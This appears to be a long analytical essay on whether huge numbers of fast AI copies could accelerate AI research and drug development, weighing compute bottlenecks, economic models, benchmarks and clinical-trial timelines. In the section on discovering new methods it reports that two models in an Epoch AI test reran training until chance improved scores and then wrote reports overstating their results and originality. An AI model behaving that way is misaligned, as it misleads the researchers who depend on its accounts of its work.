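Most of the controlled tests support Naam's view. GPT-6 Sol's team did about as well as one agent would have done for the same money, but finished faster. Ord's formula leads to a similar conclusion for very large teams. If it held for a million agents, they would do as well as one agent with 729 to about 15,600 times as many tokens, or roughly 10 to 14 doublings. GPT-6 Astra gained only two points on Artificial Analysis' index from its last 70% increase in tokens. Ten to fourteen doublings at anything like that rate would be a large improvement, but much smaller than one might expect from a million agents.

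However, Naam's longest projection extends results from experiments with at most about 100 agents to a billion agents, and nobody knows whether the same curve continues that far. Results also depend heavily on how the agents are organised. The same model solved more than twice as many of Lattimer and colleagues' problems with a better system, which is a gain on harder problems and not only in speed. A curve measured with poorly organised teams would not include this gain.

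The comparison with one agent also becomes less meaningful for very large jobs. The second Fermat team wrote about 2 billion output tokens. One copy writing 60 tokens a second would need more than a year to write that much, and would fill a million-token context 2,000 times. With good enough notes, one copy might have finished the proof, but no one has shown this. For a job of that size, a large enough gain in speed can determine whether the work gets done at all, and this is the best evidence for Giansiracusa's view.

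In his introduction to Naam's essay, the blogger Noah Smith mentions another possible counterexample. OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations for flowing fluids, and many people credit a swarm of 10,000 agents. Because this was new mathematics and not a known proof to write out, it would count against Naam's argument if a single agent with the same number of tokens would have failed. Testing that would require a matching run by one agent. Even if that agent failed, mathematics lets agents check each step, and Naam's doubts would still apply to problems where they have to wait for real-world results to learn whether an idea works.

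## A million copies doing AI research with limited computing power

AI research gives agents faster feedback than most real-world work, because its experiments run on computers. But the experiments use a lot of computing power, and the agents themselves run on the same kind of chips. In his April 2025 compute forecast for AI 2027, Romeo Dean expects a leading company to run about a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using only 6% of its compute. That is as much thinking as 50 million people could do if they never slept. Research would speed up much less than that if the copies had to wait for chips to test most of their ideas.

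### How the forecast reaches a million copies

Dean expects the world's stock of chips, measured in H100 equivalents, to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. That growth combines a factor of about 1.35 a year from better designs with about 1.65 from higher production. The leading company would have around 15 million, 6% of which is roughly a million.

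The number of copies these chips can run depends on how fast each copy must run. Dean imagines a specialised chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory that can read 720 terabytes a second. A model with ten trillion weights takes up 5 terabytes at four bits each. After Dean sets some memory aside, 11 terabytes remain for the copies' records of their text, enough for 440 copies. To write one token for every copy, the chip must read the weights and all the records, a total of 16 terabytes, which it can do 45 times a second. A thousand chips would run 440,000 copies, each writing 45 tokens a second.

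Ten chips could instead work together on only ten copies. They would read about 5.3 terabytes for each token, at a combined 7,200 terabytes a second, so each copy would write 1,350 tokens per second. But a thousand chips would then run only 1,000 copies, so total output would be about 15 times smaller even though each copy would be 30 times faster.

Dean settles on a compromise. For the last quarter of 2027, when the company has 10,000 of these chips and the model has shrunk to two trillion weights, his table gives an average of 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens per second, or 52 times human speed by Epoch AI's measure. The figure of one million copies is for the end of the year. The 600,000 copies would write about 22 trillion tokens a day, only slightly more than Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025, but these tokens would come from a much more capable model and would all go into AI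 research.

Dean calculates the number of copies from the chips' memory, but arithmetic may be the tighter limit. With two trillion weights, each token takes about 4 trillion operations, so 600,000 copies need about 10²¹ FLOP/s. That is the maximum for a million H100s at 16-bit precision, or half their maximum at 8-bit precision. Epoch AI assumed that chips running models achieve 5 to 30% of their top speed, so the forecast may be too high by a factor of 2 to 10 unless the company can use precision below 8 bits.

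### How the assumptions look in late 2026

Dean's chip figures look low, if anything. He expected the leading company to have an average of one million H100 equivalents in 2025, and Epoch AI later put OpenAI's hardware at 1.1 million. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. From Dean's starting point, that rate would bring the supply to about 270 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, although the memory shortage makes such growth harder to sustain. Cerebras already runs large models at more than twice Dean's 430 tokens per second.

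Dean assumes each copy works with only 20,000 tokens of text, perhaps a tenth of what an agent in 2026 needs. Newer model designs can make up for this by storing much less per token than the 1.25 megabytes he allows.

Efficiency is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates for the whole process of building a model, which suggest that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year. If the compute needed to run a model falls at a similar rate, the fivefold shrinkage that Dean expects during 2027 is reasonable for a model of constant ability. But he expects the model to shrink while also improving from the level of a median human researcher to far beyond any human. He attributes this to the research the copies do, so the size of the workforce in late 2027 depends partly on how much the earlier copies speed up progress.

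The forecast also assumes that the share of the company's compute used for experiments rises from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027. Because the total grows too, compute for experiments increases from 10,000 H100 equivalents to more than 5 million. Each copy would still have very little. By Dean's figures, about 1,000 employees shared the 10,000 chips in 2024, so each had ten chips for 24 hours, or 240 chip-hours, per working day. A million copies would have about five chips each, and at 50 times human speed they would do eight hours of thinking in under ten minutes. Each copy would therefore have about 50 minutes of one chip's time per eight hours of thought, nearly 300 times less than each employee had.

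Dean allows for this shortage by keeping the copies to 6% of the compute, because running more would leave too little for experiments. The company may also have less compute to move into experiments than he assumes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Dean counts some of that as training runs, so the two breakdowns don't match exactly, but a company that already uses most of its research compute this way can't increase that share ninefold.

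### The penalty for parallel work

Even with unlimited computing power, a thousand times as many researchers would not make a thousand times as much progress. Some would have the same ideas, the best projects would already have people working on them, and many results would depend on earlier ones. Economists often model this by making output proportional to L^λ, where L is the number of researchers and λ is between 0 and 1. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double output.

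With λ = 0.4, a thousandfold increase in researchers multiplies output by 1,000^0.4, or about 16. Doubling the number adds only 32%. These results depend heavily on λ. At 0.7, the same thousandfold increase would multiply output by 126.

Faster thinking avoids this penalty, because the same team does the same work in less time. Suppose a company replaces 1,000 researchers with 600,000 equally good copies at 50 times human speed. With λ = 0.4, the 600-fold increase in numbers multiplies output by 13, and the speed multiplies it by another 50, so output rises about 650-fold. If the company got the same amount of thinking from 30 million copies at human speed, output would rise only 62-fold. This is a good reason to accept fewer copies in exchange for speed, as Dean does.

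Copies of one model may have a lower λ than people, since they are more likely to think of the same things. A shared list of what each copy is trying would prevent some duplicated work, but it wouldn't make their ideas more varied.

### Combining researchers and experiments

The 650-fold gain requires experiments to speed up along with the thinking. If they don't, the result depends on how well extra thought can replace them. A standard formula from economics describes this:

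Y = (αK^r + (1 − α)L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is research output, K is compute for experiments and L is now the amount of research work, each as a multiple of its present level. The number α sets the weight given to experiments, and r sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r), and call the formula a constant-elasticity function because σ doesn't change as the inputs grow.

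With α = 0.5 and r = −1, it becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L).

If K stays at 1 and L grows without limit, the second term approaches zero and Y approaches 1/0.5 = 2, so adding researchers can at most double the output. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to a project that spends half its time thinking and half running experiments.

The next table keeps α at 0.5 and the compute for experiments at its present level.

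| r | σ | Output with 10 times the research work | Output with 1,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | None |

When r is negative, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of either one limits total output. When r is positive, they are substitutes, and this limit disappears. The rows differ by little more than a factor of two with ten times the research work, but by a factor of more than 100 with a thousand times. A company that has just begun to automate its research would therefore have trouble telling which row applied to it.

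The penalty for parallel work matters most when the inputs are substitutes. If a thousand times more copies count as only 16 times more research work, output at r = 0.5 falls from 266 to about 6. At r = −1 it falls only from 2.0 to 1.9, because the shortage of experiments already limited output.

A positive r implies that enough thinkers could improve AI without running any experiments. With r = 0.5, for example, output with no experiments would still be a quarter of L. More plausibly, careful thought replaces many experiments at first, then fewer and fewer as the remaining ones become harder to avoid. If so, a value of r that fits a company with a thousand researchers could be too high for a million copies.

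### Attempts to measure the bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper compared with researchers' wages. The companies should have shifted heavily towards compute if it can easily replace researchers, but kept nearly the same ratio of compute to researchers if they need both in fixed proportions.

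Counting compute directly, Whitfill and Wu found σ = 2.58, which means that researchers and compute are easy to substitute for each other. They then counted the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models. A single operation had become cheaper, but the largest models had grown so much that the cost of such an experiment had risen faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that the experiments had no good substitute. This version gave σ = −0.10. In theory, σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

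With α = 0.5, a thousand times more research work would raise output about 330-fold at σ = 2.58 and not at all at σ = 0. Which result is more plausible depends largely on whether findings from small models carry over to large ones. If they do, researchers can test most ideas with little computing power, and the amount needed for a near-frontier experiment matters less.

The data can't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and guessed some of the wages. They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although that number is one of the two inputs whose relationship they wanted to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company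 and year that implies about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs. A wrong ratio could ruin both results, but only if the true ratio changed over time.

Later work has not produced a better estimate. Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues describe the 2025 findings as inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets out when AI can replace human thinking in research, but leaves out shortages of compute for experiments. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill ask how much a million AIs, each better than the best human researcher, would speed up AI progress. They conclude that the existing data are too unreliable to give an answer, and that experiments are the best way to get better evidence.

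### Choosing better experiments

A company with a fixed number of chips can still learn more from them by choosing its experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models do this on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test can only describe experiments and interpret the results. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it, so a model can't score well just by being a good programmer.

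Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 and 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, with at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. They compared how much computing the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert used all 40 hours and the model reached that score in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

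Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It typically needed about 17 hours of computing to match what the best expert achieved in 40. Each of its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt.

In the formula, a multiplier of 2.3 has the same effect as 2.3 times as much compute for experiments. With r = −1, it raises the limit on what unlimited researchers could achieve from 2 to 4.6. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If that pace continued for another year, both the multiplier and the limit would grow 16-fold.

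Models' progress by the end of their 40 hours, relative to the expert's, has grown more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no acceleration. The two growth rates can differ because progress slows during an attempt. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of the final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the last 5%. A model that is always 5 points ahead will match the expert's final score in 20 hours. Its multiplier is 2, though its results are only slightly better. The three-month figure therefore shows how quickly models are saving compute on results that people can already reach, and is weaker evidence of how soon they will surpass those results.

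Better judgement is also an improvement in the quality of thinking, so most of this gain would not come from speed or numbers. One of Jaffe and Sherburn's tests isolates the effect of more thinking. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working while each experiment ran, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had ended. The model read more widely, predicted results and set conditions for stopping an experiment early. It became about 1.4 times as efficient with compute, while total cost rose by 53%. The confidence interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18 times, so there may have been no gain.

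At the extreme, AIs could replace experiments with thought entirely by predicting every result perfectly. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models closed about half the gap between the error from guessing that the score would stay the same as last time and the minimum error that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of that gap by late 2030.

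The tasks are easier than much of the research at a leading company. Each fits on one chip and has a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though this comparison is harsh because the human experts could see the method. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth working on. Every attempt used a single chip, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching a result in half the time on the same chip. It doesn't mean a company could do as well with half as many chips running side by side.

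### Discovering a new method

Models do worse when the task is to discover a new technique. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to find a better way of training a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, 75 times the budget in TasteVal. The benchmark for success was a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had not seen.

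GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much its own method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved none. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, then wrote reports that overstated how well their methods worked and how original they were. Newer models that probably remembered the human paper still couldn't fully match its results, so carrying out a good idea was also difficult.

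The two tests conflict less than they seem to. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found no truly new component in any of them. Most of the better ones combined or adapted known methods, as did most of the human experts' submissions. So TasteVal shows that the best current model can apply known methods more efficiently than an expert, while Epoch AI's test required somewhat older models to find something that known methods didn't provide. Both models in Epoch AI's test used so much of their compute repeating the same runs that lack of compute alone can't explain their failure.

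Mistaking luck for improvement would become a bigger problem with a million copies. Suppose a thousand copies each test a useless change, and random variation moves each score by about one point. The best of the thousand will probably look more than three points better than it is. To catch this error, the company has to rerun the leading candidates, which uses more of its scarce compute. In TasteVal, the strongest human experts used their first experiment to measure random variation, and they ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. A developer could probably train or instruct a model to do this more often, but the extra runs would use more compute.

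### Whether more copies can pay for themselves

Research can also increase the number of copies without new chips. If the copies find a way to run the same model with half the computing power, the company can run twice as many of them, and the larger group can look for further efficiency gains. Eth and Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such a loop could lead to extremely fast progress.

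Whitfill and Wu work out when the loop would lead to explosive progress with fixed hardware. Their answer depends on φ, which measures how past progress affects future progress. At φ = 1, a constant research effort improves algorithms by the same percentage every year. Below 1, the percentage falls as ideas get harder to find. If thinking and experiments are substitutes, progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1, so φ must be above 0 if there is no penalty for parallel work (λ = 1), and above 0.6 if λ = 0.4. If they are complements, extra copies soon stop helping, and an explosion would require φ above 1. But then even a fixed number of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

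Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research productivity rises when AI models improve by one point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which avoids having to estimate each of these numbers. By their rough calculation, the rise would have to be at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in compute or staff. Since coding agents arrived, the rise has been about 9% per point, though it seems to be increasing.

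Naam (2026) is much more sceptical, arguing in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, because further progress takes exponentially more resources. That shortfall is far larger than the factor of about 1.7 between 9% and 15%. He also wrote in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration.

Newer evidence weakens that last point. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a November report by METR on research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the change. It saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research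 right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the report.

A twofold acceleration is real progress towards the loop that Naam doubts, but it is weak evidence of what a million copies could do with a fixed supply of chips. AI companies have been adding computing power quickly, so a shortage of experiments may not have had time to appear. People also still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute. And the formula allows a doubling whether r is 0.5 or −1. With r = 0.5, a little over three times as much research work would produce a doubling, and a thousand times as much would produce a far larger speed-up. With r = −1, a doubling is the most that any number of copies could achieve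 until they had more compute or used it better.

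## Medical research, where experiments and trials set the pace

A company can run more computer experiments by buying more chips, but medical researchers also have to wait for cells to grow, animals to age and patients to get better or worse. Extra computing power does little to shorten those waits. Medicine is therefore a good test of what a huge number of fast AI copies could achieve when thinking is only part of the work.

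### Amodei's country of geniuses

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his scenario, a developer uses the computers that trained a model to run millions of copies of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can do anything a person can do remotely, including directing laboratory experiments. Each copy is also smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, so he is assuming better thinking as well as greater speed and numbers.

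Amodei lists five factors that limit what all this intelligence can do:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
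- Laws, habits and governments constrain what anyone can do, as with the legal requirements for clinical trials.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light, set absolute limits.

He expects most of these limits to loosen over time, because the geniuses could work on them too. For example, they might invent a test on cells that replaces a slow experiment on animals.

Amodei, who used to work in biology, thinks that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. These are mostly new ways to measure living things or change them precisely. The same researchers often make several of them, sometimes in small projects that nobody thought promising. For instance, biologists have known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. He concludes that talent is scarcer than experiments,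 and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. Biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

Biologists noticed the odd DNA sequences now called CRISPR in the 1980s, but took about 25 years to develop them into a gene-editing tool. This delay is weaker evidence than it seems that greater intelligence would speed up medical research. No one showed by experiment that the sequences protect bacteria from viruses until 2007. Some of the 25 years therefore went into finding out what the system did, and a cleverer biologist would have needed many of the same experiments.

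Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Both would require at least 100 times the normal pace, so he mainly doubts that results could start to arrive so soon. If a line of research needs ten six-month rounds of experiments, one after another, a laboratory pursuing ten thousand such lines at once could finish them all in five years, but none in the first year.

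*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay, repeats the definition and still predicts a century of progress in a decade. The essay is mainly about the dangers, and Amodei asks how a national security adviser should react if 50 million such geniuses appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. He adds that AI of this kind could be one or two years away, but that many of its effects on society could take a few years longer.

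### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made the opposing case in 2008. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone. Kelly argues in *Thinkism* that no mind could work out how the human body functions by reading and contemplating all the existing literature, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Simulations can run faster, but researchers still have to test them against real organisms, which takes as long as the biological processes being studied.

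Kelly mocked a scenario in which a new AI solves a protein-folding problem in a few hours. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since done a related task in minutes, predicting the shape of a protein that laboratories might have needed months or years to determine. That is a success for thinkism, but AlphaFold could replace new experiments because it had learned from well over 100,000 structures that people had found by experiment over about 50 years.

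*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that a better mind might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. The better mind could also run smaller, faster experiments, and many at once. The article describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each.

The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes the reply further. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* accepts that minds a thousand times faster would not produce technology a thousand times faster, but argues that very fast thinkers would notice they were mostly waiting and work on reducing the wait. They could look for a quicker test that is nearly as reliable, or combine several tests and untangle the messy results. Its example is the Human Genome Project, which mapped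 most of the genome in its last two years and finished two years early because researchers kept improving their methods.

Genome sequencing was unusually easy to speed up with better machines because the DNA sequence already exists to be read. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia measures what happens to people over several years, and no instrument can detect those outcomes on the first day. The argument that better tools can speed up research is therefore strongest for laboratory work and weaker for the later stages of drug development.

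### One drug from target to approval

A new drug usually starts with a target, such as a protein that seems to contribute to a disease. Researchers look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve the molecule and test it in cells and animals. Phase I trials then test the drug in a small number of people, mainly for safety. Phase II trials look for signs that it works and for the right dose, and Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. Finally, a regulator reviews the evidence.

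*Getting pharmaceutical* (2016) estimates that the work before trials takes about four years. For the remaining stages, *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives averages from 2011 to 2020 that add up to 10.5 years, so they must include the gaps between trials. The table's shares of thinking are rough assumptions that count designing the work, analysing results and writing documents as thinking.

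| Stage | Typical years | Assumed share that is thinking | Years left if thinking took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and testing a molecule before trials | 4.0 | 50% | 2.0 |
| Phase I | 2.3 | 20% | 1.8 |
| Phase II | 3.6 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Phase III | 3.3 | 20% | 2.6 |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 | 50% | 0.7 |
| Total | 14.5 | 31% | 10.0 |

By Amdahl's law, infinitely fast thinking would speed up this drug's development by a factor of only about 1.4. Thinking at 50 times human speed would be almost as fast, adding about a month to the ten years that development would take with infinitely fast thinking. Even if thinking took up half the time at every stage, the maximum speedup would be a factor of two. A tenfold speedup would require thinking to take up 90% of the calendar time, which is implausible because people have to take the drug for months and then return for tests.

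This is consistent with Amodei's tenfold figure, which is for the rate of discovery across all of biology. The country of geniuses could have thousands of drugs in development at once, even if each still took ten years. It could also change how the work is done, which matters far more than doing the same work with faster thinking.

### Fewer failures and larger effects

Most drugs that enter trials fail. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* puts success rates for 2014 to 2023 at 47% in Phase I, 28% in Phase II, 55% in Phase III and 92% at regulatory review. Multiplying these gives a drug entering Phase I a 6.7% chance of reaching the market. Estimates vary with the period and the method. The biotechnology trade association BIO (2021) found 7.9% for 2011 to 2020, and a comparison by Knowledge Portal includes a much older study that found 26.4%.

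Suppose a laboratory can test only one candidate at a time. It always spends 2.3 years on Phase I, but goes on to Phase II only 47% of the time, and so on. The average time per candidate is

2.3 + 0.47 × 3.6 + 0.13 × 3.3 + 0.07 × 1.3 ≈ 4.5 years.

With 15 candidates for each success, an approved drug would take about 68 years on average. The next table changes the success rates but keeps trial lengths the same. Its second row uses the Phase I rate that *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) gives for AI-enabled programmes at small companies.

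| Success rates | Chance of approval per candidate | Average years to an approval, one candidate at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Norstella's figures | 6.7% | 68 |
| Phase I rises to 75% | 10.6% | 55 |
| Phase II doubles to 56% | 13.3% | 38 |
| Every candidate succeeds | 100% | 10.5 |

Choosing drug candidates perfectly would save far more time than thinking infinitely fast about each one. But it would require much better knowledge of human biology, which depends partly on experiments nobody has done yet. The industry already avoids the 68-year wait by testing many candidates at once, so the main gain to society from fewer failures would be more drugs from the same number of trials.

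Trials can also be shorter when a drug works very well. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A standard rule of thumb is that each group in a trial needs about 16/d² patients, where d is the drug's average effect divided by the spread (standard deviation) of results between patients. A trial with two groups therefore needs about 800 patients if d is 0.2, but about 50 if d is 0.8. At 50 new patients a month, recruiting would take 16 months for the larger trial and one month for the smaller.

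Amodei thinks a very effective drug could get through trials and approval in about a year. In the example above, that would leave three years in total, nearly five times faster than today. But a large benefit doesn't make a drug's side effects easier to detect. If a side effect affects one person in 1,000, a trial has to give the drug to about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If a side effect takes five years to appear, a trial has to last that long to detect it.

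### Parallel trials and simulation

At Norstella's success rates, a country that tested 45 independent candidates for a disease at once would have a 96% chance of getting at least one to market, probably in about ten years. But the candidates may not be independent. Many drugs for Alzheimer's disease have targeted the same protein, amyloid, and if a target is wrong, every drug aimed at it fails. A million AI copies that share one mistaken theory could easily repeat this kind of failure.

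The supply of patients also limits parallel testing, much as the supply of chips limits AI research. The 45 candidates would need 45 programmes in Phase I, about 21 in Phase II and 6 in Phase III. Recruitment already took a median of more than 16 months in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026), and more trials competing for the same patients would make it slower.

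With better trial design, researchers can test more drugs on the same number of patients. Ten separate trials with 200 people on each drug and 200 on a placebo need 4,000 people, while one trial that compares all ten drugs with a single placebo group of 200 needs 2,200. Britain's RECOVERY trial used a shared comparison group during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its researchers took about three months to find that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, reduced deaths among severely ill patients.

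Simulation could remove whole stages of drug development. If thinking already takes no time, and a model of the human body halves the remaining laboratory work and makes Phase II unnecessary, the ten years fall to about six. Phase III would remain until people trusted the model enough to skip it, and they would first have to compare its predictions with results in real patients, as Kelly said. Records of past trials could supply part of that comparison immediately, but they would help least with a new kind of drug, because no one has taken anything similar.

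A less ambitious shortcut is to measure an early sign of benefit instead of waiting for the benefit itself. US regulators sometimes grant accelerated approval on this basis, and drugs that get it tend to finish development about three years sooner, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. Amodei hopes for a reliable early measure of ageing, because a trial of an anti-ageing drug could otherwise take decades. But early signs can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives. A trial then found that more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo.

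### What AI has changed so far

AI has shortened some of the work before trials. An early example is DSP-1181, a compound for obsessive-compulsive disorder from the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner. It entered Phase I in 2020 after less than a year of exploratory research, a stage the companies said usually takes four and a half years. They dropped the compound after Phase I.

Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company reported that the drug reached its first trial in people in under 30 months, compared with a typical four years. That saves about a year and a half, or 10% of the path to approval. In a Phase II trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20.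 This is promising, but a trial this small and short can't show whether the benefit lasts.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, has gone further. Takeda, which owns the drug, reported success in two Phase III trials in December 2025. The software company Schrödinger helped design it by combining physical simulation with machine learning, so it is "AI-designed" only in a loose sense.

Individual drugs show little about success rates, so Roland's comparison is more useful. The 75% Phase I success rate at small companies covers the latest three years and is much higher than for comparable programmes without AI. In Phase II the two groups did about equally well, and too few had finished Phase III to compare. Roland points out that AI isn't simply pushing weak drugs through Phase I, because more of them would then have failed in Phase II. However, the AI group is small, and success rates across the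 industry haven't changed.

One would expect this pattern if AI is better at designing molecules than at understanding diseases. Most of the programmes used AI to design a molecule for a known target. A well-designed molecule is more likely to be safe and to behave predictably in the body, which helps in Phase I. Phase II depends much more on whether the target was the right one.

Drug development as a whole has not become faster. The time from the start of trials to approval was 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between trials grew by three months. Drugs that finished in 2025 mostly began their trials around 2015, long before today's AI, so the figures can't show how quickly a drug that starts trials now will get through development. But AI could already have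 shortened recruitment or the gaps between recent trials, and the totals show no sign of that.

Automated laboratories have made the most progress where each experiment is short. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory to find a cheaper way of making proteins outside living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, and the cost of making a test protein fell by 40%. It could do much of this work in parallel, with an average of about 6,000 experiments per round, but the rounds still had to follow one another. That was manageable because the laboratory didn't have to wait for cells to grow, let alone for patients to recover.

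AI can also avoid some early work by finding new uses for existing drugs. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that its system Robin had proposed ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already approved in Japan, as a treatment for a common cause of blindness. People carried out the laboratory experiments, and the project took about two and a half months. Doctors already know a lot about the drug's safety, but only a trial can show whether it slows the loss of sight.

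### Whether institutions set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that delays like these are typical of powerful technologies. They say AI affects the economy in four stages: better models, useful products, early adoption and finally the reorganisation of work around the technology, which is the slowest. Factory owners, for example, first put electric motors where their steam engines had been and gained little. It took about 40 years to work out that electricity allowed a completely different factory layout, with new training and labour laws to match.

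Narayanan restated the argument in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* He expects the reorganisation of work to take decades and says it has hardly begun, even in software. He also argues that a laboratory could build AI that improves itself without achieving superintelligence in medicine, because the hard part of developing a treatment is the trials, which he says often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. That is too long for trials alone; *Trained Immunity*, a review of drug development, gives the same range for the whole path from discovery onwards. Trials and approval still account for most of that time, so the correction barely weakens his point.

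The COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence that institutions can move quickly. They took an average of seven months from the start of trials to emergency authorisation, compared with a median of nine years and four months for vaccines approved in the previous five years, according to *Global Trends in R&D* (2021). That is 16 times faster, even though the biology was the same and no superintelligence was involved. Companies overlapped the phases of their trials, governments paid for factories before the results came in, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived. People can evidently remove much of the usual delay when they want to badly enough.

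However, some of the speed came from the disease. The virus spread so fast that enough people in the placebo groups caught it within months, and the first vaccines worked extremely well. A trial of a drug that slightly slows dementia has neither advantage, whatever the regulator does. AI also can't by itself make a government willing to pay for ten factories when it may need only two.

Amodei replies that slow adoption only delays AI's effects. Writing about jobs in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he expects start-ups to either help old companies adopt AI or replace them. On medicine, he adds that doctors and patients generally use new drugs once they exist. The four-stage account therefore fits medicine less well than factories, since a hospital can prescribe a better pill without reorganising itself. The institutions that matter most in medicine are the ones that run and regulate trials.

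Unlike electricity, AI can also help with its own adoption. A million copies of an AI could search medical records for suitable patients, write the documents for each hospital and prepare the next trial while the current one is still running, which would reduce the gaps between trials and the 16 months of recruiting. One participant in an online discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident that a given bottleneck can't be avoided, when AI would apply many times more thought than civilisation has ever given to any subject.

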